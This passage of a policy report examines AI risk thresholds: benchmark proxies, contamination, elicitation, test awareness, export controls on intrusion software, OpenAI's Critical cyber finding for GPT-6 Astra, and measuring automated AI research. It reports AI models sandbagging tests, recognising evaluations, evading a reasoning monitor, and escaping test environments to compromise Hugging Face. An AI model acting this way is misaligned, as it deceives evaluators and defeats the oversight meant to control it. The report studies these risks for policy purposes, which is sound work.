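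The alert has to come early enough to cover the time until the next full assessment. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score $T$, scores rise by $g$ points a month, and $m$ months pass between assessments. The alert threshold should then be no higher than

$$A = T - gm.$$

If the critical level is 70%, scores rise 3 points a month and assessments are six months apart, the alert should be set at 52%. If scores rose twice as fast, it should be set at 34%. To allow for this, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert when models improve faster than expected.

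As with a compute filter, a false alarm does little harm, so the score needn't be a very good proxy as long as it rarely misses a dangerous model. The weakness is that the company conducts the investigation, and the framework doesn't specify what score triggers an alert. An outsider who learns that the company has raised an alert threshold can't tell whether the old one was too low or a valuable product had exceeded it.

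Other companies use scores to clear weak models. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it does worse on relevant public tests than an outside model that evaluators have found to be clearly below it. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies behind the leaders, similarly clears models that score well below both human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on cheap tests. This is probably the soundest use of a benchmark, provided the low score reflects the model's actual ability. Someone who can't answer questions about a laboratory protocol is unlikely to be a good guide to carrying it out, although correct answers aren't enough to show that someone would be.

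### What a score needs in order to track danger

WMDP tests factual knowledge, while the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) uses tasks closer to the harmful work, such as working out what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. Guessing is hard because the model must pick every correct statement and no incorrect one, and five statements allow 32 possible answers. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. In April 2025 SecureBio and its partners reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts. Yet the laboratory trial that began two months later found no significant benefit for novices with AI, whose practical skills and ability to ask a model the right questions are not measured by the VCT.

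A test is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer show which is more capable. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on WMDP-Bio, which left later models less than 18 points to gain, so a slightly better model and a vastly better one would get similar scores. Harder tests help for a while. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reports on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of 584 contest problems published in June 2025. Without outside tools, leading models solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Three months later, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the ICPC, one of the contests from which LiveCodeBench Pro draws its problems.

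Luck also affects scores more on a small test. Cybench has 40 challenges, so the draft limit of 30% meant solving 12 of them. If a model has an independent 35% chance of solving each challenge, it will score below 30% about one time in five.

A model that has seen a problem and its solution in training may score well from memory, which researchers call contamination. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Purdue University tested for it with SWE-bench, a set of real software faults from public projects. They gave models a description of each fault, but not the code, and asked which file contained the fault. The best result was 76% on projects in the benchmark and 53% on projects outside it, so some of the apparent skill was probably recall. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) addresses the problem by dating every question. If a model does much better on questions published before its training data ended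 than on later ones, contamination is the likely reason.

The ordinary version of the 14-billion-parameter IQuest model scores 40.0% on LiveCodeBench, and the version trained to reason at length scores 66.3%. Magic's threshold falls between these scores. A developer that tested only the ordinary version would conclude that it had no further work to do, even though more training could take the model well past the threshold. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. Five companies in METR's December 2025 comparison, including xAI and Magic, had no commitment on elicitation.

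### How developers can move a score

A developer may be tempted to put little effort into eliciting a model's full ability on tests of dangerous ability, because a low score avoids trouble. On tests of good behaviour such as MASK, developers want a high score and may be tempted to train for the test.

Choosing the test is the easiest method, because it requires no misconduct. *Multi-LCB* (2026) extended LiveCodeBench to twelve programming languages. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored between 31.5% and 55.3%, with five languages above 50% and seven below. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by distillation scored between 3.8% and 45.0%. DeepSeek had reported 53.1% for the same model, using different problems and settings. If a policy names a benchmark without fixing the language, problems and settings, the tester's choices can change a score by several points, which is often more than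 its distance from the threshold.

Weak elicitation is just as easy to defend. Turning off extended reasoning saves money. Testing the version that customers will get sounds sensible, but it lowers the score because that version has been trained to refuse dangerous requests and a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. The knowledge is still there for anyone who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights.

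Training can also change a score more than it changes the danger. WMDP was designed partly for developing "unlearning", methods that remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Later work found that one such method mostly hid the knowledge, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought much of it back. Similarly, training a model on many situations like those in MASK could reduce its dishonesty there without making it more honest in situations the test does not cover. Such training may be well meant and may do some good, but the score no longer measures how much.

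### Models that recognise a test

A model's own behaviour can also distort a score. xAI acknowledged in its framework that a model may act differently, intentionally or not, if it can tell that it is being tested. This matters most for limits based on tests of honesty, like xAI's, because a model that recognises MASK can pass by being honest only during the test. Recognising a test of ability distorts the score only if the model also has some reason to do badly.

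In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts to measure how well models and people could tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. That September, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in roughly 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits. By February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had stopped an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 after preliminary work. The model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo concluded it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more experimentation.

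These measurements have large gaps. Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognises a test but does not mention it. Asking a model directly whether it is in a test suggests the possibility to it, so the answer may not show what it would have noticed alone. Recognising a test also need not change a model's behaviour. But when Anthropic partly suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved somewhat worse in some cases, which suggests that awareness had improved its results. Nobody has a reliable way to use the rate of awareness to correct a test score.

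Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is rarer but has happened in experiments. In 2024, Apollo Research gave models arithmetic problems along with a document saying that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. The researchers designed the experiment to provoke sandbagging, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary tests. But it suggests a risk in publishing numerical thresholds, since later models may learn from their training data what score leads to restrictions.

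### Remedies and their costs

Fresh or secret questions reduce contamination and make it harder for developers to train for the test. But someone has to pay specialists to write questions on dangerous subjects, and outsiders can't check a secret test for errors. New questions also make old limits hard to apply. GPT-4o scored 43.4% on LiveCodeBench problems from the first half of 2024 and 32.9% on problems from the following months. Its training data ended before either period, so contamination can't explain the fall. The later problems were probably harder, so reaching a fixed limit of 50% would have taken more skill, even though no one had decided to raise the requirement.

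The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to counter weak elicitation with state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, better tools and more computing time per question. OpenAI also tests versions of its models that almost never refuse. Building such a version takes staff and computing power, and the company then has to secure a model that has no safeguards. Elicitation also has no clear stopping point, because another week of work might always raise the score.

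Fine-tuning also helps against sandbagging. In an exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, one team trained models to underperform, and another could not reliably identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method also requires a correct answer, which testers may not have for the most advanced and dangerous tasks.

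More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Developers can build them from records of real use, with some loss of privacy for users, but they can't let a model take part in a real attack to see whether it would help. Suppressing the model's internal signs of being aware of a test avoids the need for realism, but it requires access to the model's weights and may impair other abilities in ways that distort the score again.

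Outside testers could limit the developer's discretion over all these choices, especially if both sides agreed on the test, the settings and the effort before seeing any results. The developer would have to give them time before a release and access to a version without safeguards, and accept findings it did not like. Stelling and colleagues found no framework in which a company promised not to interfere with outside testing.

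## Cyber capabilities: thresholds by function

Some thresholds describe the dangerous act itself rather than a test score that stands in for it, and a product meets such a threshold if it can perform the act. Governments and AI companies have both defined thresholds for computer intrusion this way, partly because an attack program has no speed, size or species name that distinguishes it from other software.

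The Wassenaar states agreed on a functional description in 2013. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has one, and its highest level of cyber capability is Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

In 2011 and 2012, activists and researchers discovered that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against their critics. Egyptian protesters found an offer to sell a program called FinFisher in the offices of the state security service, and researchers later found the same program in emails sent to Bahraini activists. The Wassenaar states responded in December 2013 by adding controls on "intrusion software" to their list.

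They defined it as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also do one of two things:

- take data from the device, or change data on it;
- change the normal course of a running program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

Notes to the definition exclude debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track a lost device. Otherwise the definition depends only on how the software behaves, not on who runs it or whether the device's owner agreed.

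The states left intrusion software itself off the list. Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 instead covered equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and 4.E.1.c covered the technology for developing it. A company that sold spyware to a police force therefore needed a licence for the control panel officers used to direct the spying, but not for the program on the target's phone. The practical advantage is that someone who flies abroad with an infected phone does not export a controlled item, and antivirus companies can exchange malware samples.

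The scope of the technology entry was harder to limit. In export law, technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. An explanation of how an attacker could exploit a flaw may qualify, even if its author wants the flaw fixed.

### The American proposal of 2015

The EU's version took effect at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a stricter one. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for any product that included or supported zero-day exploits. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw to attack software before its maker knows about the flaw.

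The proposal alarmed security researchers because they do many of the same things attackers do. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks before a criminal does. The testers' tools have to evade detection and defeat protections, or the test would not show whether a skilled attacker could get in. The bureau confirmed that its proposal covered such commercial tools.

People who report software flaws worried more that a flaw would stay unfixed while they waited for an export licence. A software maker often wants a demonstration before it accepts that a flaw is serious, and the engineer who will fix it may be in another country. Under American rules, even sharing the details with a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export. Google said that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

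The Wassenaar controls did some of the damage independently of the American rule. In 2015 HP withdrew from a contest in Tokyo where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws in phones, citing the difficulty of getting licences in time.

The computer scientist Sergey Bratus and three colleagues had warned in 2014 that the definition described general programming methods. Tools that repair running software also change the execution path of other programs, and so do some security products. The states had tried to define what makes a program an attack, but defenders also use the techniques they described.

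The bureau received almost 300 comments and dropped the proposal. In 2016 the US government asked the other Wassenaar states to change the text, which required unanimous agreement.

### The exemptions of 2017 and the rule of 2021

The states agreed on three changes in December 2017:

- Information exchanged to get a flaw fixed, or to respond to a cyber incident, no longer counts as controlled technology.
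- The entries cover tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than the original "operation" and "communication".
- Software that only delivers updates, with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, is exempt.

The exemption for reporting flaws narrowed the control and also made it depend on purpose. An explanation of a flaw that would be controlled if sent to a spyware company is exempt if sent to the people responsible for repairing the flaw. Purpose distinguishes defenders from attackers better than behaviour does, but an official cannot determine it by examining the item.

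The American rule followed in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. It included a licence exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports", which works mostly by buyer:

| Buyer | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Most buyers in most countries | No |
| Government users in countries of concern, such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia | Usually |
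| Private buyers in China, Russia and some other countries | Yes, except to report flaws, respond to incidents or supply certain users such as banks |
| Anyone in Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria | Yes |
| Anyone, if the exporter has reason to know of a planned break-in | Yes |

The exception removed most of the burden that had alarmed researchers in 2015. Microsoft still objected that people who work together online cannot easily tell whether one of them is acting for a government. The bureau kept the restriction on people acting for governments when it finalized the rule in May 2022.

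The control has done less to stop the sales that prompted it. Italy gave the Milan spyware company Hacking Team a broad export authorisation in 2015 and did not revoke it until the next year. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar list without being a member, licensed the NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. The definition covered the products in both cases, but officials approved the exports. The general exemption for published software also leaves a gap, since anyone can download free penetration-testing tools, including some that criminals use.

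### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. The model can do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A hardened target is a system whose operators have added protections and closed unnecessary ways in.

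A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools but no human intervention, it can find flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working zero-day exploits for them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

Several of these words leave a good deal to the reader:

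| Word or phrase | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| "Many" | Whether two products are enough, or twenty |
| "Hardened" | Which protections have to be switched on |
| "Critical systems" | Whether a web browser counts, or only something like a power grid |
| "Without human intervention" | Whether setting up the target and supplying its source code counts as help |
| "Novel" | How far an attack must differ from known ones |

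In OpenAI's plain-language summaries, the High and Critical levels can look similar. *Strengthening cyber resilience*, written before the company had rated any model High for cyber capabilities, described High as covering models that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The two descriptions differ mainly in the word "many" and in how much the model does alone. Someone who knew only the description of High could reasonably have rated Astra High.

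*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 revision, called the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also objected to the emphasis on automation, because a model might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. Testing the model alone could miss that danger, which an uplift trial could detect.

A Critical model triggers a halt in development, but the framework does not specify which safeguards would allow development to resume. When OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, the company had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

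### From "cannot rule out" to release

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Astra was not involved. In early August, a few days of internal tests on Astra gave results strong enough to raise the question of whether it had reached the Critical level.

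| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Disclosed a two-week training pause and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Assessment still under way | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
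| 3 September | Astra is Critical | Released the model |

In its position of 7 August, set out in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI took the same precautionary approach to cyber capabilities at the Critical level that it had taken to biology at the High level. It paused particular activities involving the model but let those that met the new controls continue.

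OpenAI's first safeguards protected its own systems. The company isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and encrypted its weights. It also began to monitor all uses of Astra in which the model acts through tools, including training. Automated monitors read the model's reasoning and could alert staff to interrupt it. This order follows from the definition, because a model that can break into hardened systems without help might also break out of OpenAI's, and is therefore dangerous before it has customers.

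It is hard to say how much of the disruption the threshold caused. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in certain training to the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. The requirement that all Astra work meet the strictest security standard, however, came from the Critical assessment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads had yet to meet it on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing used by monitored work.

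The framework's wording leaves it unclear whether this amounted to the halt it demands. On a strict reading, once a model is Critical, OpenAI must stop all development until it has specified Critical safeguards, yet smaller-scale work continued while it was still defining some of its requirements. OpenAI can argue that until 1 September it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that by then it had specified the safeguards. But it reversed the order it had expected in 2025. It announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, and two weeks later it declared a model Critical under the old definition.

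### The evidence for the finding

The simplest evidence was a score of 100% on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting each one. The model has five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks for it if any attempt succeeds completely.

That makes a perfect score less demanding than it sounds. If each attempt has the same independent chance $q$ of complete success, the chance of a perfect score is

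$$\left(1-(1-q)^5\right)^{41}.$$

With $q = 0.7$ this is about 90%, so a model that fails three attempts in ten would still usually score 100%. The generous scoring is reasonable for this purpose because an attacker can also try again, but it makes the score a poor measure of reliability.

A larger problem was that some of the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI reports that in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. The company therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

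Neither set matches the threshold's wording very closely. ExploitBench uses known flaws and targets one component rather than a complete browser. OpenAI's experts therefore gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened, and asked it to find unknown flaws and exploit them. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working in parallel.

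Astra succeeded against the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the tested version lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to try again, which took another 12 hours. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. The second browser attempt involved a little human direction, but any attacker would have discovered the same problem by trying the exploit on the real product.

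The outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard ones, with none of the "Elite" challenges solved. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that people are not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model.

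OpenAI and Irregular could both be right. Irregular tested without access to the public internet, and the two may have differed in effort and in what they meant by "hardened". If OpenAI had wanted to keep Astra at High, it could have quoted Irregular's result and pointed out that one browser and one operating system are not "many". Its framework allows a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and this time the company judged against its immediate commercial interest.

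### Who decided

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI used this process for both the finding on Astra and its release. It published a summary of the safeguards but kept the full report private, partly because the details could help attackers.

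No government had to approve the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily". An export licensing officer would have started from the same finding about cyber capabilities and then asked who would receive the product.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, but customers did not all get the same abilities. A small group of testers could use it first for advanced cybersecurity work, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. Everyone else got a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with classifiers and monitors as further safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The American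 rule on intrusion software had already taken a similar approach, defining the software by function and then distinguishing between customers.

The timing left outsiders little chance to object. Two days before the release, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient. The public therefore had no confirmation that the model had reached the Critical threshold until OpenAI had already made its decision about the safeguards.

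### The British test

Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided evidence on the part of the definition that OpenAI's expert tests had covered least, the ability to carry out a whole attack from a general goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models received only an objective. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

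The result separates GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, from the two Astra models more clearly than any of the benchmark scores. It also shows how fast the field had moved. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The cost was low. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of $168 and about 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and about 43 hours for GPT-6 Astra. But several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

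- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, repeats this warning in its abstract.
- The network had automated protection but no defenders, human or AI, who could notice the attack and respond.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
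- A setup error gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services on which most companies rely.

The setup error and the missing protections matter most for the threshold because they affect whether the target was "hardened". The absence of defenders matters more for estimating real harm. OpenAI's definition does not mention defenders, so a model could meet it and still fail often against a company with an alert security team. Other conditions put the models at a disadvantage, and AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results.

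### Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by harm. A model reaches the critical level if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional expected harm, which depends on the number of attackers and the losses as well as on the model. The company's early 2025 version was closer to OpenAI's. It had one level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and another for models that cut the cost of a serious attack at least tenfold. Google DeepMind replaced both levels in September 2025.

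The change brought the threshold closer to the harm people fear, but made it harder to test. A tester can watch a model break into a network, and could estimate a tenfold saving by timing skilled people with and without the model, but cannot observe expected harm in a laboratory. In practice the company runs sets of hacking challenges and applies its alert threshold to the scores. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

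Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0 (February 2026). Earlier versions named cyber operations as an area to investigate but also set no threshold. The company has still responded to cyber risk by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and building safeguards against cyberattacks into its models. Axios reports that Anthropic says such safeguards prevent the behaviour that might otherwise call for a pause like OpenAI's. But Axios also reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing.

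A company without a threshold can respond to the details of each case and avoid arguments over words like "many", and it has no rule of its own to break. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical, outsiders could read in its framework roughly what to expect and compare that with what the company did, which nobody could do for Mythos Preview.

The same model can therefore be over one line and under another. The table compares Astra with two invented models:

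| Model | Wassenaar entry on intrusion tools | OpenAI's Critical level | Google DeepMind's cyber level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably not, because its makers designed it for general use | Yes | Depends on the expected harm |
| A cheap model that breaks into thousands of poorly defended small businesses | Depends on whether its makers designed it for this | No, because the targets are not hardened | Yes, if the total losses are severe enough |
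| A small, privately sold model trained only to write exploits for one obsolete program | Probably yes | No | No |

The Wassenaar entries cover only items "specially designed or modified" for a controlled use. This wording protects the makers of ordinary software, since almost any programming tool could help to write an exploit. Oddly, the most capable AI model in the table probably escapes the control because it can also do many other things, while the weakest probably falls under it. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so none of the three models crosses one.

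### The errors each definition produces

The original export definition mainly produced false alarms. Suppose defenders exchange information about how to exploit a flaw 100 times for every sale of spyware to an abusive government. If a rule covered both equally, about 99% of the cases it caught would be false alarms. Better technical wording could not have solved this, because the defender and the attacker are doing the same thing. The exemptions helped because they depended on the purpose and the buyer, which cannot be determined from the software itself.

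OpenAI's safeguards also hinder defenders. The company expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that its monitors might block legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. This burden is lighter than a licence requirement because a blocked user can often continue after a review or apply for wider access. But OpenAI's own staff decide on applications, and rejected applicants cannot appeal to a government official.

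The greater weakness of the company definition is that the developer decides whether its own model meets it. The bureau published its 2015 proposal as a draft, so critics could show in their comments what the rule would do before the bureau adopted it. OpenAI's definition is just as public, but the result depends on how the company interprets "many" and "hardened", and on tests against products that it has good reason not to name. OpenAI interpreted these words strictly when it assessed Astra, but they would also have allowed the opposite conclusion, which a company under more commercial pressure might have reached.

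Decisions that a model is *not* Critical will also become harder to trust. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance if the model attempted it. The September finding stands, because Astra underperformed only when instructed to and a high score cannot come from underperformance, but a low score from a later model would be weaker evidence that it lacks dangerous capabilities.

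OpenAI could remove some of its discretion by defining the disputed terms before it tests the next model. It could fix the number of products that counts as "many", list the protections that must be switched on, and give the list to an outside tester such as AISI in confidence. These details would have to change often, since a system that counted as hardened in 2025 may no longer do so by 2027, and a developer that knew the targets could train its model to avoid or pass the test. An outside body could reduce that risk by choosing the targets and revealing them only after the test.

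## Automated AI research: thresholds by rate of progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Writing better training code hurts nobody directly, but Anthropic argues that faster AI research could by itself make the threats covered by its other thresholds develop very quickly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds that defences may not keep up with new models, and that developers may understand those models less well. Anthropic also expects that AI systems may by then do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, which would let a model with dangerous goals tamper with the evidence about itself.

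A threshold for automated AI research cannot describe a specific attack, as a biological threshold can, because faster research does not lead to any particular one. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm for cyber and biological misuse, but consider this impossible for automated research because it has no precedent. They instead measure how much faster models are improving than they used to.

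### Three companies' definitions

| Threshold | What meets it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Its human staff |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause | The rate expected without AI, and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |
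| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used AI to make progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully automate the work of AI researchers | Human researchers |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time for several months | Progress in 2024 |

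A model that could speed up research does not meet Google's acceleration threshold until someone has used it to do so, with visible results. Anthropic's threshold can be met by a forecast of such acceleration. OpenAI's High level concerns how much a model helps researchers rather than how fast models improve.

### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a year in which training compute grows 3× and algorithms become 3× as efficient. Together they have the same effect as a 9× increase in compute. Doubled progress means fitting two such years into one, so the increase is

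$$9^2 = 81,$$

rather than 18. More generally, if a normal year multiplies effective compute by $G$, a year at $s$ times the normal pace multiplies it by $G^s$.

If compute still grows only 3×, better algorithms have to supply the other 27×. Since $27 = 3^3$, algorithmic progress must run at three times its normal pace. Researchers can't achieve that just by working three times as fast, because they also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two inputs matter equally:

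$$\text{pace of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times E},$$

where $L$ is research labour and $E$ is the compute available for experiments. With $E$ at its normal level, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.

Doubling researchers' productivity does much less. It raises the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, so the year's total is

$$3 \times 3^{1.41} \approx 14.$$

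Overall progress is then only about 21% faster than normal. OpenAI's High level describes roughly this situation if an assistant adds as much labour as the researcher it helps, so a company could reach that level with little visible change in how fast its models improve.

Cotra estimates that AI must multiply labour by about 4 to 9 to double the rate of progress at first, and perhaps by 10 after several months, because the easier discoveries run out sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but a figure of 2 or 3 would have been hard to reconcile with doubled progress.

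Anthropic's February 2026 policy described compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one year. Readers pointed out that this could refer to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in capabilities.

In July, Anthropic changed the threshold again, so that it also requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9× to 3× a year without AI, but AI kept it at 9×. AI would then have doubled the rate relative to progress without it, which could have met the April wording but does not meet the July wording. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend is not a sign of this. The argument is reasonable, though a company in this example would depend heavily on AI for its research and still be below the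 threshold.

### Finding a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a procedure that outsiders could repeat:

1. Measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. They suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which stays useful as long as some of its component tests remain hard.
2. Fit a trend to a company's scores over a fixed earlier period. Its slope, in points per year, is the baseline $r_0$.
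3. Compare the latest leading model with an earlier one from the same company, released at least three months before.

If the two models score $C_n$ and $C_{n-k}$ and appeared at times $t_n$ and $t_{n-k}$, the company has crossed the threshold when

$$\frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}} \ge 5\,r_0.$$

The factor of 5 comes from OpenAI's Critical level. Anterola and colleagues treat it as equivalent to Anthropic's doubling because a year at double speed and three months at five times the speed each gain an extra year of normal progress. The proposed line is a minimum that all three companies could accept, but a company whose progress doubled and stayed doubled would never reach a factor of 5, even though it would meet Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration.

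The paper's worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 in November 2025, 134 days earlier, so Anthropic was gaining about 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well short of 5.

The first two results below are the paper's own. The others change one number in its calculation:

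| Choice | Pace relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview against Opus 4.5 | 2.66 |
| Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6, released only 61 days earlier | 3.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores two points higher | 2.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores two points lower | 3.04 |
| Anthropic releases Mythos Preview 60 days later | 1.84 |

A two-point difference in score matters because this baseline rests on only two models, and the researchers read the scores off a chart. The choice of period also matters. If progress was already speeding up by 2024, a baseline from that year is steeper than one from 2018 to 2024, and later models look less exceptional. A baseline that moved forward each year would hide even more of the acceleration. If the pace rose by 50% a year, it would always be 1.5 times the previous year's pace, even though after four years it would be about five times the original.

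The index can also mislead, because Anthropic computes its own version from a different selection of tests and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. A single test could hardly replace the index, since models eventually complete almost all of a test's tasks. Anterola and colleagues considered METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, but by May 2026 few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

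### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's earlier judgements had relied heavily on private evidence. In February 2026 the company acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its previous threshold for AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its risk report that month drew on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably.

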